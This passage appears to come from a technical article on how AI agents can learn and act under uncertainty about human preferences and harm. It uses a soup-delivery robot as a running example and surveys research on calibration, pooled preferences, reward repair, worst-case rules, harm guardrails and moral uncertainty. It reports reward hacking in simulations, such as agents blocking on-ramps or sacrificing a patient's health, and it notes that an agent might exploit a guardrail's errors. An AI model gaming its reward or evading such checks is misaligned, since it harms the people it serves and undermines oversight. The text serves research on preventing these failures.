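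Here a larger λ means a narrower prior. If λ is 1 and z is 1 for passing close and 0 otherwise, the uncertainty about passing close starts at 1. It falls to 0.1 after 99 comparisons in which only one of the two outcomes involved passing close. It would stay at 1 after any number of comparisons in which neither outcome involved passing close. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies the Laplace approximation to a trained reward model, using a final layer with only about 512 weights.

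Uncertainty estimates are useful only if they are calibrated. If a model assigns an answer a 70% probability, people should give that answer about 70% of the time. *RewardUQ* tested two types of ensemble, a Bayesian final layer and a method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The researchers trained the models on three datasets, each with 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons, and tested them on a separate benchmark.

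In the detailed calibration results, for language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the predicted probabilities were off by less than 10 percentage points on average. The upper and lower bounds were off by less than 1 point, but this measure counts an error only when the true frequency falls outside the bounds, so very wide bounds would also score well. The Bayesian final layer did best in most settings, though not on one of the three datasets, and it benefited greatly from starting with a network already trained as a reward model. The smaller models' near-certain predictions tended to be slightly overconfident, and the researchers suspected that overconfidence also limited the gains from using larger models.

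These figures are encouraging, but the researchers deliberately left out the later stage in which a language model trains against the scores. That stage can lead the model to produce responses unlike those in the comparisons, and calibration matters most and is hardest to check for such responses. The way people record their answers may also be a problem. Hahami and colleagues point out that standard training treats a preference held with 51% confidence the same as one held with 99%.

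### Pooling answers from people with different values

So far the answers have come from one family. Developers usually pool answers from many people, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a single reward model learns from the pooled answers. They call anything that affects an answer but isn't available to the reward model "hidden context". It includes who the person is, what her instructions were, and what she believes the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that such beliefs influence people's preferences.

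A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons provably ranks options by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. Here, an option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options. It depends on how often people prefer the option, not on how much they would gain or lose from it.

Suppose h is 0 for 60% of families and 10 for the other 40%, and nobody makes mistakes. The average loss from the short way is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5, so the long way, at 3, is better. But 60% of the answers are for the short way, so the fitted model ranks it higher. If h were 10,000 for the 40%, they would give the same answers, and a robot using the fitted model would still take the short way past their infants.

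The ranking can also change if people compare more options. If someone could fetch the soup instead, at a cost of 5, the 60% would rank this last, while the 40% would rank it between the long way and the short way. The short way would still win 60% of its comparisons on average, but the long way would now win 70%, because everyone prefers it to fetching the soup. The fitted model would therefore rank the long way first, although no family's values have changed. A majority would still prefer the short way to either alternative, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such violations of majority rule among the known failures of Borda counts.

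Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most users have high incomes and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American programme for low-income students. A chatbot trained with a reward model fitted to users' answers mentions the grant less, which greatly harms the students who need it. The fitted ranking usually does match the average if values vary between people in the same way for every option. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can recover the average in every case from pooled comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

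Noise in people's answers helps somewhat, because people with weak preferences answer against them more often than people with strong ones. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how much average utility a method may still lose in the worst case. With each person's utilities scaled from 0 to 1 and one comparison per person, any method can fall short of the best possible average by a factor of about β/2. If β is 10, people may get only a fifth of the utility they could have had. For RLHF the factor is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β when training must also keep the language model close to its earlier version. Researchers dispute whether RLHF does this badly in practice. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a reply by Oko and colleagues, who call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner" in their title.

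Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that gives each response a range of scores instead of one. The range represents disagreement in people's judgments, so it needn't shrink with more data, unlike the uncertainty that an ensemble is meant to measure. They tested the model on a dataset in which people had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and the model wasn't told which were which. It detected the conflict between the two criteria, as the responses explained only 53% of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data.

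They also collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. When they judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, the best version of their model scored the harmful answer higher for 13%. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. So recording disagreement can protect people from a harm that the pooled score hides, if the robot gives weight to the worst scores.

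### Repairing a written objective

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) introduces Preference-Based Reward Repair, in which the robot keeps the designer's written proxy and uses comparisons to learn a correction to add to it. Unlike inverse reward design, the method doesn't assume that the proxy led to good behaviour in training. It needs a reference policy, which is an existing way of behaving that need not be very good.

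The program first trains a policy on the proxy. People compare recordings of this policy with recordings of the reference policy, and the program fits a correction to their answers. It then trains a new policy on the corrected reward and repeats the process. Each correction minimises the sum of three terms:

misfit to the comparisons
+ λ₁ × squared correction to pairs that the proxy ranks correctly
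+ λ₂ × squared correction to the preferred recording in pairs that it ranks wrongly

The second term discourages changes where the proxy already agrees with people. The third determines how the program corrects a disagreement. Suppose the soup robot's proxy counts only minutes, and a parent says that the short way is worse than the long way. The program could lower the score of the short way or raise the score of the long way. Because the third term penalises changes to the long way's score, the program mostly lowers the score of the short way, which the proxy had overrated. Both penalties fade over time, so the program can later correct other mistakes.

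Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulations with known cases of reward hacking:

| Task | Fault in the proxy | What the robot or program learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when infections are low |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money |
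| Controlling self-driving cars | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp so that other cars can't join |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Visits a sprinkler that makes them look watered |

The researchers ran each method three times and scaled the results so that the reference policy scored 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scored 1. Repair produced policies that scored above 0 in all four tasks. After the first round of comparisons, no competing method outperformed it, including methods that learned a reward function from scratch. In every task except traffic control, repair was significantly better than each competitor in at least one round. Replacing the three-part formula with the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit made the results worse and less stable.

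The comparisons were simulated from the true reward function, and each covered complete runs. A run of the insulin task has 5,760 steps, so a real doctor might find two runs hard to compare. In that task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, which suggests that the reward still had some faults. The repaired reward is also a point estimate, so it gives the robot no information about which parts of the proxy nobody has checked.

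Because demonstrations, proxies and comparisons leave different things undetermined, a robot can sometimes use one to fill a gap left by another:

| Evidence | What the robot observes | What it assumes about the person | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The course of action she took | She knew her options and usually chose one with a low cost | Differences between cost functions that would lead to the same behaviour |
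| Written proxy | The proxy and the environment she wrote it for | She tended to write proxies that worked well there, and had its hazards in mind | The weight of anything that made no difference to behaviour there |
| Comparison | Which of two outcomes she calls worse | She makes fewer mistakes when the costs are further apart, at an assumed rate | The zero point, the scale apart from the assumed noise, and the relative cost of outcomes that no chain of comparisons links |

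## Choosing an action when the harm function is uncertain

The soup robot needs a rule for choosing a route based on its belief about h. The usual rule, which the robot has followed so far, is to minimise expected cost. With the original prior, the short way has an expected cost of 2.3 and the long way costs 3, so the robot takes the short way.

The robot would get the same answer if it replaced its belief with the average of h, 1.3, and planned as if that value were certain. The short way would then cost 1 + 1.3 = 2.3, as before. This works for any set of candidates, because the average of a route's costs is the route's cost under the average cost function. A robot that gives h = 0 a probability of 0.87 and h = 10 a probability of 0.13 also has an average of 1.3, so in any house it would choose the same routes as a robot that was sure h was 1.3.

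So if a robot minimizes expected harm and has to act on what it already knows, the spread of its belief doesn't affect its choice. The spread matters if the robot can learn more before it acts, for instance by asking a parent, or if its decision rule gives extra weight to the bad possibilities.

### Rules that give extra weight to bad cases

The most cautious of the common rules is to choose the action with the least harmful worst case. The short way could cause 11 units of harm and the long way at most 3, so the robot takes the long way.

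A tail average, which financiers call conditional value at risk, is less extreme. The robot averages the cost over only the worst part of its belief. For the short way, the worst 40% of the probability consists of h = 10, with probability 0.1, and h = 1, with probability 0.3. The average cost over this part is (0.1 × 11 + 0.3 × 2) / 0.4 = 4.25, so the robot takes the long way. Over the worst 80%, the average is 2.625, so the robot takes the short way. The choice switches when the tail is 65%. A tail of 100% gives the expected cost, and a very small tail gives the worst case.

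Minimax regret compares each route with the best one available under the same candidate. The short route has a regret of 8 minutes if h is 10. The long route's regret is at most 2 minutes, which occurs when h is 0. The robot takes the long route because its maximum regret is smaller.

Three of these calculations lead to the long way, but they differ in how much delay they justify. Suppose the safe route took longer than 3 minutes. The table gives the longest safe route that the robot would still take:

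| Decision rule | Longest safe route the robot would take |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | 2.3 minutes |
| Average over the worst 80% | 2.6 minutes |
| Average over the worst 40% | 4.25 minutes |
| Minimax regret | 6 minutes |
| Worst case | 11 minutes |

The worst-case and minimax-regret rules don't use the probabilities. If the mother once carried soup past the cot herself, the probability that h is 10 would fall from 0.1 to about 0.00005, but a robot using either rule would keep taking the long way unless somebody removed h = 10 from the list.

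In practice, an improbable harm function usually does drop out of the worst-case calculation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took the worst case over reward functions sampled from the posterior, and a sample may not include an improbable candidate. A sample of 10 from the soup prior has a 65% chance of including h = 10, and a sample of 50 has a more than 99% chance. If the probability of h = 10 had fallen to 0.00005, even a sample of 1,000 would include it only about 5% of the time. The number of samples therefore affects how cautious the robot is, and a designer could easily choose it for speed without noticing this effect.

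### A harm of a million with a probability of one in a million

Suppose the designer adds one more candidate, h = 1,000,000, with a probability of one in a million. This adds about 1 minute to the expected loss of the short way, raising it from 2.3 to about 3.3 minutes. The robot now takes the long way because of a candidate to which it assigns almost no probability. Philosophers discuss extreme versions of this problem under the name "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger gets someone to hand over money by claiming that refusing will lead to an enormous loss.

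One can defend the robot's decision as ordinary prudence. People pay for insurance against fires that will probably never happen, and the robot gives up only 2 minutes. The new candidate also adds exactly as much to the expected harm as h = 10 did, since 0.1 × 10 and 0.000001 × 1,000,000 are both 1, so someone who accepts the old calculation needs a reason to reject the new one.

Ignoring any candidate below some small probability instead would also be flawed, because the robot's choice could depend on how the designer divided up the candidates. A designer could split a candidate with a probability of one in 100,000 into ten slightly different versions with a probability of one in a million each. If the cut-off lay between those two probabilities, the robot would take the danger into account before the split and ignore it after.

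The case against the decision starts with how large an h of 1,000,000 is. If passing close raises the chance of a scald by 1 in 1,000, and scalds are the only concern, this value means that the parents would accept a billion minutes of delay, about 1,900 years, to prevent one scald. No one has evidence that the probability of this is one in a million rather than one in ten million, but the robot's route depends on the difference. At one in ten million, the expected harm would be 2.4 and the robot would take the short way.

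There is also no natural place to stop adding candidate harm functions. A harm of a trillion minutes with a probability of one in a billion would add 1,000 minutes to the expected harm, and the robot would leave the soup in the kitchen. Someone else might then add a candidate under which late soup is a catastrophe, and the robot would hurry past the cot again. Its behaviour would depend on which remote possibilities its designers happened to think of.

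Repetition doesn't help either. If a robot stumbles once in a million trips, a company with many robots will see roughly the expected number of accidents. But if the uncertainty is about a value that all the parents share, either every trip past an infant does a million minutes of harm or none does, so the average harm per trip won't match the expected harm however many trips the robots make.

The objections seem stronger to me as criticisms of the prior than of expected cost, because the same candidate changes the results of the more cautious rules far more. With expected cost, the longest safe route the robot would take rises by 1 minute. It rises from 4.25 to about 6.75 minutes with the average over the worst 40%, from 6 minutes to almost a year with minimax regret, and from 11 minutes to almost two years with the worst case.

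Evidence can remove the problem quickly, perhaps too quickly. With noisily rational choice and β at 1, a mother with an h of 1,000,000 would practically never carry soup past the cot, so seeing her do it once would eliminate the candidate. If the designer assumed that even this mother would do it 1% of the time through inattention, the candidate would keep a probability of about one in 80 million and add only about 0.01 minutes to the expected cost. Seeing her take a detour once would instead make the candidate about four times as probable.

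### Worse than what?

Worst-case planning has another weakness that expected cost doesn't share. Suppose the robot considers a candidate under which passing the infant is harmless but the soup itself does 100 minutes of harm, perhaps because of an allergy. The short way would then cost 101 and the long way 103. These are now the worst cases for the two routes, so the robot takes the short way past the infant. The possible harm to the infant no longer affects its decision, even though the soup would do the same harm on either route.

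The zero point of each candidate is arbitrary, yet it can strongly affect the choice of a robot that plans for the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if one option has a value of zero under every candidate, such a robot will always choose it unless some other option is better under every candidate.

In the soup example, a robot that minimises its worst-case cost chooses differently depending on which route it uses as the zero point, even though its belief about h is the same. If it measures costs from the short way, the long way costs 2, 1 or −8, depending on h. The worst case is 2, so the robot takes the short way. If it measures from the long way, the short way costs −2, −1 or 8. The worst case is now 8, so the robot takes the long way. The expected cost of the short way is 0.7 lower than that of the long way with either zero point.

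A worst-case robot therefore needs a reference point, something to which every candidate assigns the same value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three:

- **The starting state.** The robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure what people want.
- **Average behaviour in the training environment.** The robot falls back on doing what the designer's proxy would have made it do there.
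- **The other available routes.** The robot looks for a route that compares reasonably well with the alternatives under every candidate.

For the last of these, they subtract the logarithm of the normalising constant from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In the soup example, the worst case is then 8.0 for the short way and 2.1 for the long way. These values are close to the maximum regrets of 8 and 2 because the best route contributes most of the constant. Minimax regret avoids the problem in the same way, by comparing each route with the best route under each candidate.

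Average training behaviour worked best as the default in Lavaland. "Inverse Reward Design" suggests this is because the test maps, despite the lava, usually still allowed a route like those in training. It says the right choice probably depends on the situation. Average training behaviour would be a poor default in a house where the familiar behaviour is itself dangerous, such as one with a new baby.

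The robot also has to decide whether to take the worst case once for a whole path or separately at each step. Suppose a 1-minute route passes a sleeping infant and then an elderly man in an armchair. Under one candidate harm function, passing the infant does harm equivalent to 10 minutes of travel and passing the man does none. Under the other, it is the other way round. The route's total is therefore 11 minutes under either candidate. If the robot takes the worst case at each step, it uses one candidate for the infant and the other for the man, and gets 21. It would then choose a 15-minute route that avoids both people, even though the 1-minute route is better under both candidates.

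Taking the worst case at each step is thus more conservative, but in Lavaland it was much more reliable than taking a single worst case for the whole path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect sampling is the reason. When each step has its own worst case, the robot needs only one sample that gives lava a low reward, and a different sample can do the same for another terrain. A single worst case for the path requires one sample that gives every dangerous terrain a low reward, and a small set of samples may not include one. The step-by-step version is also easier to compute, because a path's worst-case reward is still a sum over its steps.

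### A bound on the probability of harm

These rules weigh harm against delay. A designer might instead forbid any action that is too likely to do harm and let an ordinary planner choose among the rest. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) examines how such a guardrail could work when nobody knows the true probability of harm.

Choosing an action when the harm function is uncertain is like taking advice from a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Averaging the members' predictions can fail if the correct member is in the minority. Listening only to the most alarmed member is safe, but it lets one member with a baseless theory block every action. One answer is to listen to the most alarmed member whose theory is still plausible.

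To decide which theories are plausible, the program lists them from the most to the least probable, given the evidence so far. With P₁ for the probability of the first theory on the list, and so on, it keeps theory n if:

Pₙ ≥ α × (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1, and a smaller α keeps more theories. The program then takes the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true probability of harm is no higher than this, at every moment and for every action, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that:

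α < δ × prior probability of the true theory

The proof relies on a limit to how far the evidence can mislead a Bayesian. If the true theory starts with a probability of 0.1, the reciprocal of its probability starts at 10. When the evidence comes from the true theory, this reciprocal doesn't rise on average, so Bengio and colleagues liken it to a share price from which no investor can expect to profit. The chance that it ever grows twentyfold, to 200, is therefore at most 1 in 20. So with 95% confidence, the probability of the true theory never falls below 0.005, and any α below 0.005 keeps the theory on the list.

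In the soup example, suppose the parents would judge the short way harmful with probability 1% if h is 0, 5% if h is 1 and 60% if h is 10. The average under the prior is 8.1%, so a guardrail that rejected only actions with an average above 10% would let the robot pass the cot. With α at 0.004, the program keeps all three candidates and the bound is 60%, so the program rejects the short way. If the mother then walked past the cot with soup herself, the program would drop h = 10 and the bound would fall to 5%. Dropping it could be a mistake, but a mother with an h of 10 would very rarely do that.

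The same α would exclude the candidate with an h of 1,000,000 from the start, so the guarantee would not cover a family for whom this candidate was true. To cover them with 95% confidence, α would have to be below one in 20 million, and the program would then keep almost any candidate that the evidence had not made extremely improbable. The designer still has to choose between prudence and paralysis, but now does so by setting α.

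Bengio and colleagues consider candidate theories of both how the world works and what counts as harm, and they don't require anyone to write down a definition of harm. They do need harm to be an event that either happens or doesn't, and they need a source of data that carries information about it. They leave finding such a source to future work. The true theory must also be on a finite or countably infinite list. Because nobody knows which theory is true, nobody knows its prior probability, so a designer can't check that α is small enough.

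As long as the sensors work, a theory that predicts when harm occurs and a theory that predicts when the sensors record harm will fit the data equally well. If α is small enough, the program probably keeps both. This is useful when an action would disable the sensors, because the theory about actual harm can still predict harm, provided it counts disabling them as harmful.

They tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with 10 arms. Ten yes-or-no features described each arm, and the program had to work out which of 1,024 possible combinations of features determined the payout. A payout above a certain threshold made the machine explode, so pursuing reward conflicted with the agent's safety. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 turns for each setting.

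When α was near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was near 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average prediction, though sometimes with more explosions and less reward. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The formula requires an α below about 0.00005 for 95% confidence here, because each possibility starts with a probability of 1 in 1,024. The theorem therefore gives only a weak guarantee for most of the settings that let the agent do anything useful.

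Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities had trouble when it allowed a 10% risk of an explosion on each action. Over 25 actions with that risk, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%. The limit on a single action therefore has to be far stricter than the risk people would accept for a whole day.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a mentor could rule out such theories by demonstrating safe behaviour. A working system would also have to estimate the probabilities with a neural network, and the agent that proposes actions might learn to exploit the network's errors.

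### Discounting uncertain rewards

Two methods from 2026 build caution into training, so that the robot learns cautious behaviour from the start. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value of an action by a measure of doubt:

score = average value / (1 + λ × (a × disagreement among models + b × disagreement among people))

The program trains five estimators of each action's value and measures how much they differ and how much human ratings of the action differ. In the experiments, λ was 2 and the weights a and b were each 0.5. An action worth 10 with no disagreement scores 10, while one worth 12 with a disagreement of 1 on both measures scores 12/3 = 4.

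On a 10 × 10 grid, traps gave a reward of 4 but were bad under the true objective, and the goal gave a reward of 10. In the last 100 episodes of training, a standard learning program visited the traps about 4,290 times and Singha's visited them 274 times, a reduction of 93.6%. Three established methods that make learning more conservative did no better than the standard program. In another of the paper's comparisons, for the same grid and period, the counts were 141 for the standard program and 10 for Singha's. The reduction is again more than 90%, but the discrepancy makes the absolute numbers hard to interpret.

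A smaller experiment separated the effect of measuring uncertainty from the effect of acting on it. The standard program hit the trap 16.2 times. Measuring the models' disagreement and the people's disagreement without using either in the score reduced this only to 13.5. Discounting the score by the models' disagreement alone gave 4 hits, by the people's disagreement alone 9, and by both about 0. This fits the point about expected cost, that a robot can measure its uncertainty accurately and still act as if it had none.

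However, the test made the method's task easier. Its three annotators were simulated, and Singha programmed one to rate the traps erratically, so disagreement marked exactly the places the robot should avoid. If real people all overlooked the same danger, and the models also agreed, the robot would apply no discount.

The formula also depends on the zero point, and Singha proves that doubt lowers a score only when the estimated value is positive. The soup robot's rewards are all negative, because they are costs with the sign reversed. The short way has an average reward of −2.3 and a spread of 2.9 across the candidates. If that spread is used as the models' disagreement, the short way scores −2.3/3.9, or about −0.6. The long way has no spread and stays at −3, so the robot's doubt only raises the score for passing the infant. If the designer added a reward of 20 for delivering the soup, the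 short way would score about 4.5 and the long way 17, and doubt would lower the short way's score as intended.

### Training against a set of possible rewards

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) returns to the worst case but replaces the posterior with a simpler set of reward functions. The set contains every reward function that has a given correlation r with a written proxy in the situations that a reference policy encounters. The proxy is right up to its scale and zero point when r is 1, and useless when r is 0. The robot learns the behaviour with the highest worst-case reward over the set.

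It might seem impossible to search through so many functions, but the worst one has a formula. Apart from constants that don't affect the choice, the guaranteed score of a new way of behaving is:

score = r × A − √(1 − r²) × √(D − A²)

A is the new behaviour's average proxy reward, scaled so that the reference policy has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. D measures how far the new behaviour departs from the reference policy, and it grows quickly if the robot spends time in situations that the reference policy rarely visits. Suppose A is 2 and D is 5. If r is 0.9, the score is about 1.36, so the new behaviour is worth adopting. If r is 0.4, the score is about −0.12, so the robot should stay with the reference policy, which scores 0. The method also provides a reference point, because every reward function in the set gives the reference policy the same average.

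Liu and colleagues compared this max-min method with ORPO, an earlier method that trains on the proxy itself but penalises departures from the reference policy. They used the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks on which other researchers had tested reward repair, and added a chatbot. In this table, the reference policy's true reward is 0 and higher numbers are better:

| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min |
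|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

The max-min method had a better worst case than ORPO in every task, by a factor of more than 80,000 in the pandemic task. In that task, max-min also earned more true reward than the reference policy, while ORPO earned less. But in three of the five tasks, max-min earned less true reward than ORPO, because it is also designed to handle reward functions that turned out not to be the real one.

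The worst-case columns measure what the max-min method optimises, so they favour it. ORPO also did poorly partly because its estimates of how far the robot had strayed from the reference policy were inaccurate. When Liu and colleagues trained the estimator more thoroughly, ORPO's worst case improved in all four tasks where they tried it. For tomatoes it reached −1.1, slightly better than max-min.

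Some of the reward functions in such a broad set are absurd, and guarding against them wastes effort. Liu and colleagues therefore tried a version that allows only weighted sums of known features. This version's true reward was 16.5 for traffic and 3.7 for the pandemic, better than the general version on both. It also produces the weights of the worst reward function, which a designer can read to see where the proxy is most vulnerable. But when they judged it on features missing from the proxy, its worst case fell from 0.20 to −0.12 for traffic and from 0.65 to −0.17 for the pandemic.

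The results depend on r, which nobody can measure without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst case. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. A poor choice of r can make the worst case much worse. When they judged the traffic policies at an r of 0.3, the policy trained at 0.3 had a worst case of −268, while the one trained at 0.5 had a worst case of about −19,500, as bad as ORPO's. They suggest starting with a moderate value when there is no better information.

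## Putting different harm functions on one scale

Averaging different harm functions makes sense only if their values share a common unit, and a person's choices don't determine one. If a harm function H fits her choices, so does k × H + c, for any positive k and any c, because it ranks every option and every gamble in the same way. A robot can learn even less from error-free comparisons alone. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that such comparisons reveal the ranking of the options but not the size of the gaps between them.

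The constant c doesn't affect how the routes compare on average, since it adds the same amount to every route. But k determines how much a candidate influences the result. After the mother's single detour, the probabilities that h is 0, 1 and 10 are 0.284, 0.320 and 0.396. Measured in minutes, the expected loss is 5.28 for the short way and 3 for the long way, so the robot takes the long way.

Now suppose the designer rescales each candidate so that the better route scores 0 and the worse route scores 1. The short way is worse only if h is 10, so its expected score is 0.396. The long way is worse under the other two candidates, so its expected score is 0.604. The robot now takes the short way past the infant, although every candidate still ranks the routes as before.

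Measuring harm in minutes of delay assumes that a minute is equally bad under every candidate. A person with an h of 10 might care more about the infant than a person with an h of 1, or she might mind waiting less. If passing close is equally bad under both candidates, a minute of delay is a tenth as bad when h is 10 as when h is 1. The short way is then worse by 0.8 when h is 10, not by 8.

| What the candidates have in common | Expected cost of the short way minus that of the long way | Robot's choice |
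|---|---|---|
| A minute of delay is equally bad under all three | +2.28 | Long way |
| Passing close is equally bad if h is 1 or 10, and a minute is equally bad if h is 0 or 1 | −0.57 | Short way |
| The gap between the two routes is equally large under all three | −0.21 | Short way |

The mother's behaviour can't show which row is right, because the predicted choices depend only on β multiplied by the costs. If the designer divides the costs under h = 10 by ten and multiplies β by ten for that candidate, the predictions stay the same. A designer who uses one β for all the candidates has therefore assumed a common unit, perhaps without noticing.

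The best unit depends on what the robot is unsure about. Minutes are a sensible choice if it knows how much the family minds waiting but not how much they fear a scald. In the reverse case, the second row is more accurate.

### Comparing moral theories

Philosophers call a more general version of this problem intertheoretic comparison. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She may know these facts and still not know what she ought to do, because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

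Their default rule is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option:

expected choiceworthiness of an option = sum of (probability of each theory × choiceworthiness of the option under that theory)

If choiceworthiness is the negative of cost, maximising expected choiceworthiness is the same as minimising expected cost. MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule for theories that have a common unit, and recommend other methods when the theories supply less information. The main objection is that a common unit may not exist. Ecoffet and Lehman note in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that if one theory's values are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second gets undue weight just because its numbers are larger.

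Some comparisons seem possible even between very different theories. Rebecca, another of the book's examples, thinks a good life is equally likely to consist of pleasure or of self-realisation. She could have a life of pleasure with little self-realisation, or a life of study with almost no pleasure. A third life would give her nearly all of both, missing only one cocktail on the beach and one morning of contemplation. MacAskill and colleagues think she should clearly choose the third. Agreeing with them requires believing that losing a cocktail matters less under one theory than losing nearly all self-realisation matters under the other. The soup robot's choice, between 2 minutes and 8, is much less extreme.

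Acting on the most probable theory avoids comparisons between theories, but the robot's choice can then depend on how finely the designer divides the candidates. The soup robot would act as if h were 10 and take the long way. If the designer splits this candidate into h = 9.9 and h = 10.1, each with probability 0.198, the most probable candidate becomes h = 1 and the robot takes the short way, although its beliefs have barely changed.

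The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman reply that two versions count as one theory only if a person is certain never to face a choice on which the two differ. MacAskill and colleagues answer with the case of Tracy, who is 98% sure that benefits to worse-off people count for more but doesn't know by exactly how much. If she gives 98 possible formulas a probability of 1% each and utilitarianism 2%, she has to act on utilitarianism because it is the most probable single theory.

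The robot could instead choose the option that is most likely to be right. This rule doesn't depend on how the designer divides up the candidates, but it ignores how much is at stake. In one of the book's cases, Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare does or doesn't matter morally. Two of her options are each fine under one view and extremely wrong under the other, while a third is slightly wrong under both. The rule excludes the third option because it has no chance of being right, even though it seems like a sensible compromise. In the soup example, a robot following this rule would go past the infant, because the short way has a 0.604 probability of being better.

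### Giving every theory an equal say

Ecoffet and Lehman propose that a theory's influence should depend on its probability and not on the scale of its numbers. One method that does this is variance normalisation, which gives every theory the same spread:

normalised cost = (cost of the option − average cost of the options) / standard deviation of those costs

With only two routes, each candidate's gap becomes the same size, so the soup robot again takes the short way. Ecoffet and Lehman avoid this insensitivity to stakes by averaging the variance over all the situations an agent meets. Suppose that on half of the robot's trips the long way takes 12 minutes instead of 3. On those trips the short way is better under every candidate, but by 11 minutes if h is 0 and only 1 minute if h is 10. On the 3-minute trips, the gap is then small compared with the candidate's typical gap across all trips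 if h is 0 or 1, and large if h is 10, so the robot takes the long way.

The main objection to variance normalisation is that adding an inferior option can change which of the other options the robot chooses. Suppose the robot again normalises over a single decision, but someone could also fetch the soup at a cost of 5. Fetching isn't the best option under any candidate, but including it makes the normalised expected costs −0.15 for the short way and −0.47 for the long way, so the robot switches to the long way.

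Ecoffet and Lehman found the same effect in a simulated trolley problem, where an agent can divert a runaway trolley from a group of people towards one bystander. Their version of deontology counts only the harm that the agent causes. They added a "doomsday" action that harms many people, which neither utilitarianism nor deontology would choose. Adding it increased the spread of the utilitarian scores more than that of the deontological scores, which weakened the utilitarian argument for diverting the trolley. As a result, the agent did nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley.

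They also tested Nash voting, in which each theory gets an equal budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and the program weights the votes by the theory's probability. This method was unaffected by the doomsday action, but in a single decision every theory spends its whole budget on its favourite, however little is at stake. This fault was less severe when the agent faced two trolley problems in a row with one budget, because a theory with little at stake in the first saved votes for the second. The agent also never compromised when it could push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing. Diverting the trolley was a tolerable second choice under both theories, but the agent always took the more probable theory's favourite action. In a further experiment, the agent occasionally did compromise after training that hid from each theory which opponent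 it faced.

Some such fault is unavoidable. Arrow's theorem, from voting theory, implies that a single theory must dictate the outcome of any non-random method that ignores irrelevant options and never picks an option when every theory prefers the same alternative.

| Method, applied to one decision | Choice between the two routes | Choice when fetching is also possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost in minutes | Long way | Long way |
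| Most probable candidate | Long way | Long way |
| Option most likely to be best | Short way | Short way |
| Variance normalisation | Short way | Long way |
| Nash voting | Short way | Short way |

Designers could also try to learn a common scale from people. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest asking experts for it directly, or inferring it from what people say one should do under moral uncertainty. For example, a designer could ask someone which route she would take if she were 60% sure that h is 0 and 40% sure that it is 10. Her answer would give the designer some information about units that can't be learned by asking her only about cases where h is known.

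### Whose harm the robot measures

The same problem arises when a robot adds up harm to different people. Suppose the mother has an h of 10, and an old couple are waiting for the soup and care only about time. If each person's harm is scaled from 0 to 1, the mother loses 1 when the robot takes the short way, and each of the couple loses 1 when it takes the long way. The couple's wait then outweighs the infant's safety by two to one, so the robot takes the short way. If everyone's harm is measured in minutes instead, the mother loses 8 and the couple lose 4 between them, so the long way does less total harm.

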